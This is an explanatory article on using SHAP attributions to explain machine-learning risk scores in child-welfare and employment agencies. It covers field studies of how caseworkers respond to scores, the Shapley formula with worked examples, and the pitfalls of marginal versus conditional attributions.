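# Using SHAP explanations to build trust in machine-learning risk scores used by social agencies

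## What social agencies use risk scores for, and why trust in them is at issue

A risk score is a number or band that a statistical model gives a case to show how likely a stated outcome is, such as the removal of a child from home within two years. Child-protection, employment and welfare agencies use these scores to help decide which cases get an investigation, a home visit or a training place. The model computes the score from factors, which are single facts about the case, such as a child's age or the number of past reports about the family. Some models combine hundreds of factors, and the person reading the result may see only the score. SHAP is a family of methods that divide a score among its factors, giving each an attribution, a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Showing what went into a score is meant to help staff, managers and the people scored judge better how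 far to trust it.

Agencies use risk scores mostly to decide whom to attend to first, because they cannot look closely at everyone. In the United States, more than seven million children a year come into contact with child protective services because someone suspects abuse or neglect, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report that agencies investigate around half of all such reports. A child left in danger may die, while a needless investigation burdens and stigmatises a family. Other agencies are limited by staff. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, describe a mental-health outreach team that could take on only 200 people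 at a time and housing inspectors who could visit about 300 buildings a month.

### A hotline call and a jobseeker registration

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score on its child-abuse hotline since August 2016. The call screener first records the allegation and the names of the people involved. The screener checks the names with the caller and against official records, adds any relevant household members missing from the list, and only then generates a score, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

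The score runs from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to screen the report in, which means a caseworker will investigate it, and a supervisor decides. A supervisor who wants to screen out a report with a score of 18 or more must go through an override procedure, according to Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), who watched this work in the county's office for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. If a report named several children, the screen showed only the highest of their scores, at least in the first version of the tool, which Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*.

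Descriptions of what the score predicts differ. Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. Kawakami and colleagues describe a high score as a high risk of future placement, meaning foster care. Placement is an official decision, and a child can suffer harm without it. A reader who takes a score of 19 to mean "this child is probably being hurt" has misread it before seeing any explanation.

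Between 2015 and 2021, a private company developed a model for Austria's public employment service to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project stopped in 2021 over privacy objections and the model never went into live use. *Better Together?* (2024), a study built around an employment prediction algorithm of this kind, lists the facts the model would have needed when somebody registered as unemployed: gender, age group, citizenship, education, occupational group, health impairment, the regional labour market, past employment and, for women only, care obligations.

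A logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact and turns the sum into a probability, would then have produced one score for short-term prospects and another for long-term ones. The counsellor would have used these scores to choose support, such as a course, and could have moved the person to a different group by giving a reason. Agencies in Germany, Poland and the Netherlands have also used profiling tools for jobseekers. A high score here indicates good prospects, and it informs a decision about help rather than intrusion, though withholding a course can also do harm.

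### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Three groups of people might read an explanation of a score: frontline staff, the agency's managers and overseers, and the people scored. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who draw on more than a hundred public-sector projects, give each group a different purpose. (They also list the developers, who use explanations to find bugs.)

Frontline staff have little time for each open case. An explanation might help them notice that a score is based on something irrelevant and decide whether to act on it. It might also help them choose what to do. A pupil who may not graduate because of bullying needs different help from one who can't get to school, and the score alone doesn't show which problem a pupil has. Amarasinghe and colleagues concede that such explanations are not truly causal, so using them to choose a remedy takes more caution than using them to spot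 a dubious score.

Managers, policymakers and regulators focus more on the model as a whole than on individual cases. Before adopting it, they want to know whether it relies on reasonable factors overall, and afterwards, whether it produces the results they intended. Their view of a tool can differ from that of the people using it. In *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) conducted 26 interviews with caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two county agencies. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as a source of information and accountability, while practitioners complained that they had a limited understanding of it and that it fit poorly with the content of the report in front of them.

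The people scored want reasons too, along with a way to correct errors and some idea of what they could change. In Allegheny County, families and their lawyers may not know the scores, according to 2022 reporting on the Pulitzer Center site. Schmude and colleagues showed the Austrian model to a dozen jobseekers, former jobseekers and job counsellors, and let them ask any questions they liked before voting on whether to adopt it. The group asked 28 questions about which factors the system used and why. They also asked what the agency hoped to achieve and what options there were for correction, and one jobseeker asked about a right of appeal. An attribution can answer part of the question about factors, but none of the others. Participants who saw high risks in a system most wanted to know the intentions behind it.

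### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

The same study suggests a problem with aiming for trust, which is that people may become more confident without feeling that they understand a system better. Schmude and colleagues ran identical sessions with another dozen people about a health-monitoring wristband for older adults. Of the 24 participants across both sets of sessions, nine became more confident in their vote, but only four said they understood the system better, and six said they understood it less well. The sample is tiny, and the explanations were a researcher's spoken answers, not attributions.

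Trust is the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is what a person does with its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review research on the difference and point out that somebody may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. An agency should want warranted trust, meaning reliance on a score when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers mostly call this appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance.

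Suppose a risk score supports the right decision on seven of ten reports and the wrong one on three. A slightly sceptical screener follows six of the seven good scores and one of the three bad ones, making eight correct decisions, six by following the score and two by overruling it. The agency then adds a polished explanation to the screen, and the screener, reassured, follows all ten scores. Trust has risen, and so has reliance, from seven cases to ten, but correct decisions have fallen from eight to seven. If the agency judged the explanation by asking staff how much they trusted the tool, it would count this as a success.

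Real scores are harder to judge right or wrong because they are probabilities. Douglas County, Colorado, uses a similar 1-to-20 tool. When Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, a child there with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement outside the home within two years, and a child with a 20 had a 35% chance. Even with the highest score, then, most children would not enter care in that time. Such a tool can still be useful. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of lead hazards in housing. If 5% of homes have them and 30% of a model's picks are correct, inspectors find hazards six times as often as they would by choosing homes at random, though they still find none on 70% of their visits. An explanation would be useful there if it helped inspectors see which picks to skip.

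Scores can also be miscalculated. For a time, a technical glitch in Allegheny County caused call screeners to see wrong scores, an episode that *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines. An earlier analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff, as a group, compensated for the erroneous scores. Kawakami and colleagues later found that screeners check scores against information the model doesn't have, which likely explains this. One screener recalled a high score that seemed to come mainly from the record of a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overrode the score, even though the screen showed no explanation for it.

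Overruling the tool also reduced racial disparity. Cheng and colleagues calculated that following the Allegheny score alone would have produced a 20% gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children in the tool's first two years. The gap was 9% when staff made decisions with the tool, so more trust in the score would have widened it. But the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes its developers had trained it on, so we can't assume every override was an improvement.

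A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method, such as SHAP, produces after training. An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can read directly. Neither guarantees warranted trust, and experiments that tried to improve it have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They counted seven in which the interventions had a positive effect, five in which they had a negative effect and six in which they had no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they are weak evidence about experienced caseworkers.

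### What staff do with a score that comes without reasons

Eiermann and colleagues had unusually direct evidence on this from verbatim transcripts of the meetings in which Douglas County caseworkers decide what to do with reports. The county was running a randomised trial in which only some teams could see the score, and it agreed to film the meetings. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, going through the family's history and then the new report, and teams with access were supposed to open the score only after a first discussion. The screen showed the score and its associated placement rate, but no reasons for the score. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

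When the score matched what a team already thought, the team noted this and moved on, and the researchers saw nobody question such a score. Staff were unsure how to interpret middling scores. One caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." The placement rates on the same screen might have helped, but in the transcripts staff discussed only the score.

Staff talked most about the score when they disagreed with it, and mostly they gave reasons to discount it. One caseworker guessed 8, learnt that the score was 15, and stuck with 8. Staff argued that the model gave too much weight to old history or to things like alcohol, or that it had no information about a new stepparent or a counsellor already working with the family. They were partly right, since the model took no account of the current report. But they also wrongly expected parents' criminal records to raise scores, when the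 model had no data on those records.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a high score changed. In one, a score of 16 led a team to re-examine ambiguous injuries it had been ready to pass over. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to alert colleagues already handling an open report on the same child. Across the transcripts, a regression of screening decisions on scores showed no association (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04).

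This is very different from automation bias, and the researchers saw no principled resistance to the tool either. It is harder to tell whether staff used good judgement, because the study didn't follow the children afterwards to see how many of the dismissed scores were right. But it looks bad that staff tested scores only when they disliked them. The recordings were also made in only one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and staff knew they were being filmed.

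Haim and Vaithianathan tried to measure the effect on decisions at a much larger scale, in an unnamed county in the western United States. Vaithianathan also led the team that won the contract for the Allegheny tool, according to Allegheny County. In December 2021 the county in the study introduced a 1-to-20 score with a colour, from green to red, and a risk category. Because of a technical limitation in the case-management system, the score could appear in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones, which made the afternoons a natural comparison group. The data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain 129,479 observations, each representing one child in one report. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before the tool arrived from the gap afterwards and attributes the remainder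 to the tool.

Haim and Vaithianathan found that access to the score had modest effects. It lowered the screen-in rate for low-risk reports and moved some screened-in cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment, but had no such effect on higher-risk reports. The changes faded over time even as staff consulted the tool more often, and the researchers suggest that screeners had either absorbed its predictions or begun to disregard them. Colour may have had a small effect, since reports just above the boundary between orange and red were screened in more often than those just below it, though most other boundaries made no difference.

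The result deserves less confidence than 130,000 observations would suggest. The effect estimates use only about 22,800 observations for the tool's availability and 6,845 for its actual use. Timestamps from before the tool's launch were too unreliable to tell mornings from afternoons, which Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge made a simple difference-in-differences impossible. After launch, teams screened in 48% of morning cases and 37% of afternoon cases, although the average risk score was the same. This raw gap is in the opposite direction from the headline result. Teams may always have screened in more cases in the morning, but this can't be checked without reliable timestamps from before launch.

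The adjusted estimates are also uncertain. With all controls included, the extra drop for low-risk reports where staff used the tool is about seven percentage points and is significant only at the loosest conventional level. In the availability figures, high-risk reports rose by about eight points relative to very-low-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of no effect at the upper end. That rise is closer to the result of the Douglas County trial, where Eiermann and colleagues report that staff who saw scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases. The safest reading is that the score alone shifted some decisions a little, in a pattern these data can't establish.

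Earlier interviews in Allegheny County show that staff who are not given the reasons for a score may try to work them out themselves. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors when the tool had been in use for about five years. The screen showed them only a number or a message about mandatory screening. The county had deliberately told them little about the model because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners bet informally on what a score would be. Some staff ran the model twice, once with a family member left out, to see what that person contributed to the score, which is a crude version of the comparison that SHAP makes systematically.

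Staff often guessed correctly which factors counted, but were less reliable on whether a factor raised or lowered the score. They believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but the model's weights lowered the score for additional children. One screener said that the allegations made no difference, then saw a score rise after adding new ones. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Episodes like this added to distrust of the tool.

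Staff relied on the score anyway, at least some of the time. Several told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to disagree with it too often, because an analytics team reviewed their overrides, and some at times went along with it against their own judgement. They also had to write a justification whenever they overrode a high score, and they saw little use in doing so. An agency that measured trust by how often staff agreed with the score would have counted these reluctant agreements as trust. Several staff wanted to know more about how the model reached its scores, so that they could judge when to believe them. One screener asked to see just the top three things influencing the score.

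## How SHAP divides a risk score among the facts of a case

Rerunning a tool without one family member, as some Allegheny screeners did, gives a rough measure of that person's share of the score. This works for one fact at a time, but the shares don't add up to the score. If two facts matter mostly in combination, leaving out either one removes their combined effect, so that effect is counted twice. SHAP avoids this by adding the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the score.

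Lloyd Shapley proposed the averaging rule in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn something jointly and have to divide it. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes each player's share as their expected pay-off. For a risk score, the players are the factors, and the rule divides the gap between the score and the baseline among them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, though other researchers had already used Shapley's rule to explain single predictions. The paper showed that six existing methods all had the same form, a baseline plus one number per factor, and that only Shapley's rule gives those numbers certain desirable properties.

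### The formula

The rule uses v(S), the model's expected output when only the factors in the set S are known. When S is empty, v(S) is the baseline, which Lundberg and Lee define as the model's average prediction. Most models can't run with blanks in their input, so the software fills the blanks with values from other cases and averages the outputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways to choose those values.

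The attribution of factor i, written φ(i), is then:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors in the model, and S is any set of factors that leaves out i. Σ means that we calculate the expression for every such set, including the empty one, and add the results. |S| is the number of factors in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The second bracket is the change in the expected output from adding i to S.

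The first bracket is a weight. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1 by convention. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the weight as the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the factors arrive in random order. The attribution is the average amount that i adds over all orders of arrival.

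### A worked case

In an invented case, the child is an infant (I), the family has three past referrals to the agency (R), and the household receives benefits (B). The model gives a 34% risk of removal within two years. Its expected output for each set of known facts is as follows.

| Facts known | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 10% |
| R | 18% |
| I | 14% |
| B | 12% |
| R and I | 30% |
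| R and B | 20% |
| I and B | 16% |
| R, I and B | 34% |

There are 24 percentage points to divide, the gap between 34% and 10%. Start with the past referrals, R, which can join four different sets:

- Joining first, R moves the expected risk from 10% to 18% and adds 8 points. The weight is 0! × 2! ÷ 3!, or 1/3.
- Joining after I alone, it moves the risk from 14% to 30% and adds 16 points. The weight is 1! × 1! ÷ 3!, or 1/6.
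- Joining after B alone, it moves the risk from 12% to 20% and adds 8 points, again with a weight of 1/6.
- Joining last, it moves the risk from 16% to 34% and adds 18 points. The weight is 2! × 0! ÷ 3!, or 1/3.

The attribution is (1/3 × 8) + (1/6 × 16) + (1/6 × 8) + (1/3 × 18), which is 2.67 + 2.67 + 1.33 + 6, or 12.67 points.

The same calculation gives 8.67 points for I and 2.67 for B. Listing the six possible orders gives the same averages and makes it easier to see why they add up.

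| Order of arrival | R adds | I adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, I, B | 8 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| R, B, I | 8 | 14 | 2 | 24 |
| I, R, B | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| I, B, R | 18 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| B, R, I | 8 | 14 | 2 | 24 |
| B, I, R | 18 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Average | 12.67 | 8.67 | 2.67 | 24 |

Every order starts at 10% and ends at 34%, so each row adds up to 24 points, and so do the averages before rounding. (The rounded averages add up to 24.01.) The screeners' method of leaving out one thing at a time would use only the figures for joining last: 18 for R, 14 for I and 4 for B. These add up to 36, which is 12 points more than there are to divide. Using only the figures for joining first would give 8, 4 and 2, which add up to 14 and leave 10 points unexplained.

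The missing points come from interactions. On their own, R adds 8 points and I adds 4, but together they raise the risk by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. The extra 8 points appear only when the model has both facts, so SHAP credits them to whichever of the two is added later. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets 4. A further 2 points appear only when all three facts are present. SHAP credits these to the last fact added, and since each fact comes last in a third of the orders, each gets 0.67. The attribution for R is therefore 8 on its own, 4 from its interaction with I and 0.67 from the three-way interaction. For I it is 4 + 4 + 0.67, and for B it is 2 + 0.67.

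A caseworker looking at a chart of the three attributions would see 12.67 points for past referrals and might not realise that part of this figure depends on the child being an infant. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) offers a partial remedy, SHAP interaction values, which show each pair's joint effect separately. In the invented case, the interaction between R and I is worth 8 points when benefit receipt is unknown and 10 when it is known. The method would average these to 9 points and assign 4.5 to each factor.

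Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 online workers to divide a rise in a patient's disease risk between two symptoms. The risk had risen from 20 to 80 because the patient had both a fever and a cough. Most often, participants split the 60 points equally, as SHAP does, though some gave more to one symptom or the other. This result gives some support for an equal split, but only in a simple case where the two symptoms played identical roles.

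*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a more troubling example. Suppose a model multiplies its factors together, and the factors are independent and each average zero. Every factor then gets the same attribution, even if one has a far larger value than the rest. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader could not tell from the chart which factor matters most.

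### What the formula guarantees

The baseline plus all the attributions equals the model's output for the case, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A reader can therefore check that a full list of attributions accounts for the whole gap between the case and the baseline. If a screen shows only the ten largest attributions, the reader also needs the sum of the rest to do this check. Local accuracy doesn't show whether the score is right. If Allegheny's screens had shown attributions during the technical glitch, those attributions could have added up correctly to the wrong scores.

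The second property, missingness, means that a factor absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. This is less useful for agency records than it sounds, because a gap in a file can itself be a factor. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used SHAP to explain a child-welfare model in Colorado that had a factor for parents with missing dates of birth. That factor received an attribution like any other.

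The third property is consistency. If a model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before to every set of other factors, its attribution can't go down. Lundberg and colleagues found that an older method for decision trees broke this rule. In their first model, the risk is 80 if a patient has both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. The second model adds 10 points for a cough, so a cough matters more. For a patient with both symptoms, the older method lowers the cough's attribution from 40 to 25 because the second tree splits on cough first, while SHAP raises it from 30 to 35.

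Shapley's own conditions, as Sarpong and Commey set them out, overlap with these. The attributions must add up to the total being divided. Two factors that add the same amount to every set of other factors must get equal attributions, and a factor that never changes the expected output must get zero. Finally, if a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, a factor's attribution must be the sum of its attributions in the smaller models. Only Shapley's formula meets all four conditions. Kumar and colleagues object that the last condition is mathematically convenient but has little intuitive appeal when a model's factors interact.

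Both uniqueness results take the method for calculating v(S) as given. They don't specify which cases to average over for the baseline or what to substitute for an unknown factor, so two analysts can follow the formula exactly and still report different attributions.

### The shortcut for linear models

A linear model multiplies each factor by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the factors are also independent of each other, the order of arrival makes no difference, as a short derivation by Kumar and colleagues shows. While a factor is unknown, it contributes its coefficient times its average value. Once it is known, it contributes its coefficient times its actual value. The change is the same whatever else is known, so there is nothing to average:

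φ(i) = coefficient × (value − average value)

The baseline here is the model's output for average values of all the factors. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's constant term instead, but the attributions then add up to the score only if the averages cancel out.)

Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the risk score for each past referral, and the average child in the comparison group has 3.5 referrals. A child with two referrals gets an attribution of 0.3 × (2 − 3.5), or −0.45, so a chart would show the two referrals as lowering the risk. The attribution is negative because the child has fewer referrals than average. A child with no referrals would get −1.05, so the two referrals still make this child's score 0.6 higher than it would be with none.

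Something very similar happened in the tool that Zytek and colleagues built, which labelled score-lowering factors as protective. A child's two past referrals counted as lowering the risk because the average child already reported to the agency had more. A caseworker who doesn't know about this comparison could easily take the bar to mean that the model treats a history of referrals as a good sign.

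### Log-odds and 1-to-20 bands

The 0.3 in this example is in log-odds, the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its factors. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk has odds of 10 to 90, or about 0.11. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −2.2. A 50% risk has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Log-odds can take any value, so a model can keep adding to them, whereas adding to a probability could push it below 0 or above 1.

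The drawback is that a log-odds attribution doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. Subtracting 0.45 multiplies the odds by about 0.64, whatever they were before. That lowers a 10% risk to 6.6%, a fall of 3.4 points, but a 50% risk to 39%, a fall of 11. A caseworker therefore can't tell from a bar labelled −0.45 how many percentage points a factor took off the risk. The invented family's attributions were in percentage points because the calculation used probability as the output. Running it on log-odds would have given different numbers and could also have changed the factors' relative shares.

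Agencies that show a score from 1 to 20 have to convert the model's prediction to that scale. In the Colorado county, a regression model using 461 factors predicted the likelihood of removal, and the county's tool converted that prediction into the score. If the software calculates attributions before this conversion, they add up to the model's output minus its baseline, not to the displayed score. Suppose an agency gives a score of 19 to every case with a risk between 30% and 40%. The invented family, at 34%, gets a 19. Subtracting the 2.67 percentage points for benefit receipt leaves 31.33%, which is still a 19, so this attribution has no equivalent on the 1-to-20 scale.

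An agency could instead run SHAP on the 1-to-20 score itself. The attributions would then add up to the displayed score minus the average score. But the score moves in whole points, so a factor that made a real difference to the probability could get an attribution of zero in one case and one full point in another that was near a cut-off.

### How software avoids computing every combination

With three factors there are eight sets to evaluate. Each extra factor doubles the number, so 20 factors make about a million sets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 factors. For the Colorado model's 461 factors, the number of sets has 139 digits. The shortcut works for linear models, but other models need a different method.

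KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It calculates v(S) for a sample of the possible sets of factors, then fits a regression that predicts v(S) as the baseline plus one number for each factor in the set. These numbers are the attributions. The regression gives most weight to very small and very large sets, where the effect of a single factor is easiest to isolate. It must also match the baseline and the full score exactly. The attributions are estimates of the Shapley values, and would be exact if the regression used every possible set.

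The invented family has only three factors, so this can be checked by hand. With three factors, there are six sets besides the empty and full ones, and all six get the same weight. If the baseline is fixed at 10% but there is no requirement to match the full score, the best fit is 10.4 for R, 6.4 for I and 0.4 for B. These add up to 17.2, which is 6.8 points short of 24. Adding the requirement raises each number by a third of the shortfall, about 2.27 points, giving 12.67, 8.67 and 2.67.

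Lundberg and Lee built KernelSHAP by modifying LIME, another attribution method, which fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs near one case. Both methods use a weighted regression, but LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb, so its attributions may not add up to the score or may break the consistency property. Findings about how people use LIME charts may still be informative about SHAP, since the two kinds of chart can look alike even though the numbers they show differ.

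TreeSHAP is for models made of decision trees. A tree sorts a case through a series of splits, such as whether there have been more than two past referrals, until it reaches an endpoint with a predicted value. If a split uses an unknown factor, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Repeating this for every set of known factors would take far too long. TreeSHAP instead works down each tree once and tracks what proportion of the possible sets would lead to each branch. It keeps a separate tally for each size of set because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size.

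Many models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Because Shapley values are additive, TreeSHAP can handle each tree separately and then add up the attributions. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 100 factors and 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep. At that speed, an agency could show attributions on screen during a hotline call.

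### An attribution is not a cause

The invented family's 2.67 points for benefit receipt are part of the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Kumar and colleagues describe this as answering the question "why this score rather than the average?" They add that the average may not be what anyone expected. There may be no real family with the average score of 10%, and an experienced caseworker who had heard the allegation would be unlikely to start from the average for all cases.

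The 2.67 points don't show how much the family's score would fall if it stopped receiving benefits. When R and I are known but benefit receipt is not, the expected risk of 30% is an average over families with and without benefits. The calculation doesn't include the score for an otherwise identical family known to receive none, so somebody would have to change that input and run the model again to find it.

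Even the sign of an attribution can mislead people about how to change a score. Kumar and colleagues describe a one-factor model whose output averages 0 and reaches its maximum of 2 when the factor equals 1. A person with a value of 1 gets an attribution of +2 and might think that a higher value would raise the score further, but any change would lower it. A jobseeker trying to improve an employment score could make the same mistake.

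Changing an input can affect the score and the child differently. If receiving benefits is a proxy for poverty, taking them away could lower the score while making the household poorer and the child less safe. Past referrals can't be undone, and a service that helped the family might not change any of the model's factors. The model also predicts removal rather than harm, so a factor can raise the score simply because agencies have tended to remove children from such families.

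Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and real data satisfy even more rarely. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg, who helped create SHAP, warn against using tools like SHAP to choose what to change to get a different outcome. When Zytek and colleagues asked child-welfare screeners what they would like to see next to a score, the screeners expressed some interest in what could be changed about a child to reduce the risk. The model couldn't show this because it hadn't been trained on causal relationships. To find out whether home visits reduce removals, for instance, an agency would have to compare families who received visits with similar families who didn't, ideally in a randomised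 trial.

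## Why the same score can yield different attributions

Shapley's formula doesn't specify what value to use for a factor treated as unknown, and the choice affects the attributions. The marginal version of SHAP uses values from the whole comparison population, regardless of the known facts. The conditional version uses values typical of people who share the known facts. Suppose the calculation includes a child's age, six months, but treats school attendance as unknown. The marginal version may use a teenager's truancy record, while the conditional version uses the value for other infants, who have no school record.

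In the notation of the formula, the two versions define v(S) differently:

- **Marginal:** keep the case's own values for the factors in S, take the other values from each person in the population in turn, and average the model's outputs.
- **Conditional:** average the model's outputs for people whose values for the factors in S match the case.

Researchers also call these the interventional and observational versions. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two versions agree only when the factors are independent. Agency records rarely meet that condition, since low income, poor housing and past referrals tend to occur together.

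### A model that never reads ethnicity

Suppose a model gives everyone a base risk of 10% and adds 20 percentage points for receiving benefits. The file also records ethnicity, but the model doesn't use it. Half the population receives benefits, and the recipients are exactly the members of one ethnic group. A family in that group scores 30%, against an average of 20%, so SHAP has 10 points to divide among the features.

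| Facts known | Expected risk, marginal | Expected risk, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 20% | 20% |
| Benefits | 30% | 30% |
| Ethnicity | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP differ only when ethnicity is the one known fact about the family. The marginal version then averages over benefit receipt in the whole population. Half of the population receives benefits and scores 30%, and the other half scores 10%, so the expected risk is 20%. The conditional version averages only over the family's ethnic group, where everyone receives benefits, so the expected risk is 30%.

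Two factors can be added in only two orders, so each attribution is the average of two numbers. In the marginal version, benefits add 10 points whether they come first or second, and ethnicity adds nothing either way, so the attributions are 10 for benefits and 0 for ethnicity. In the conditional version, whichever factor comes first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each attribution is 5.

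Both attributions follow the formula exactly. The marginal version measures how much each input moved the model's output, while the conditional version measures how much knowing each fact helps predict the score. Anyone who knows this family's ethnicity can already predict a score of 30%, even though the model doesn't use ethnicity.

A marginal value of zero for ethnicity therefore doesn't clear the model of discrimination, since everyone in the ethnic group scores 30% and everyone else 10%. A model that added 20 points for ethnicity and ignored benefits would produce the same scores as this one. The marginal version would attribute all 10 points to ethnicity in that model, while the conditional version would still attribute 5 to ethnicity and 5 to benefits, so it couldn't show which model uses ethnicity. The conditional value of 5 for ethnicity doesn't prove discrimination either, because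 that also depends on whether the agency has a good reason to use benefit receipt. The agency can find the 20-point gap between the groups by comparing their average scores.

### Correlated and duplicated factors

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. The marginal version requires the model to score people who couldn't exist. In the invented case, these are members of the ethnic group who receive no benefits, and scoring them does no harm because we know the model's rule. But a model trained on real records has learnt little about such combinations, and its output for them may be arbitrary. They give the example of a model with three factors, one of which is the product of the other two. If that factor's value is taken from another case, it will almost never equal the product. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic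 cases but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial ones, so the attributions looked fair.

The conditional version of SHAP avoids combinations of factors that no real person could have, but analysts have to estimate how the factors are related for every set of known facts. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this extra modelling as a disadvantage compared with the marginal version. Two analysts who both choose the conditional version can get different attributions for the same score if they estimate these relationships differently.

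Duplicated facts cause another problem for the conditional version. For the invented family from the previous section, with benefits left out, past referrals add 8 points on their own and 16 once infancy is included. Infancy adds 4 points on its own and 12 once past referrals are included. The attributions are the averages, 12 for past referrals and 8 for infancy.

If the file records infancy twice, as an age band and as a flag for children under one, the second entry adds no information but changes the attributions. Past referrals now come before both infancy entries in only a third of the possible orders, so their attribution becomes (1/3 × 8) + (2/3 × 16), or 13.33. Each infancy entry gets 3.33, for a total of 6.67. The child and the score are unchanged, but 1.33 points have moved from infancy to past referrals.

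Kumar and colleagues prove the general result and explain what it means for fairness. If a sensitive factor has a perfect proxy, two audits of effectively the same model can produce different attributions for that factor, depending on whether the proxy is counted separately. In the benefits case, adding a flag for housing support received by exactly the same families would cut ethnicity's attribution from 5 points to 3.33.

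As a remedy, Frye and colleagues propose using only the orders in which causes come before their effects. An analyst who believes that ethnicity affects benefit receipt, perhaps because employers discriminate, would then always add ethnicity first and give it all 10 points. Ethnicity's attribution for the same family could therefore be 0, 5 or 10. Kumar and colleagues consider the remedy's dependence on prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

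An agency that reports using SHAP may have used either the conditional or the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but in practice KernelSHAP fills in missing factors with values from the population, which makes it marginal. Kumar and colleagues class the original TreeSHAP as conditional, yet it would still give ethnicity zero in the benefits case, because a tree contains no information about a factor it never uses. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, describes the conditional version as standard.

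### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is wrong and that the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a particular model did should use the marginal version, which is true to the model, while someone using a model to study the world may prefer the conditional version, which is true to the data.

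In "True to the Model or True to the Data?", Chen and colleagues use the example of a person refused a loan, who needs an explanation of the model itself. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's factors by marginal and by conditional SHAP values. They then set the factors to their average values one at a time, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is more an illustration than a test, because in a linear model a factor's marginal attribution is exactly the amount that the log-odds change when the factor is set to its average.

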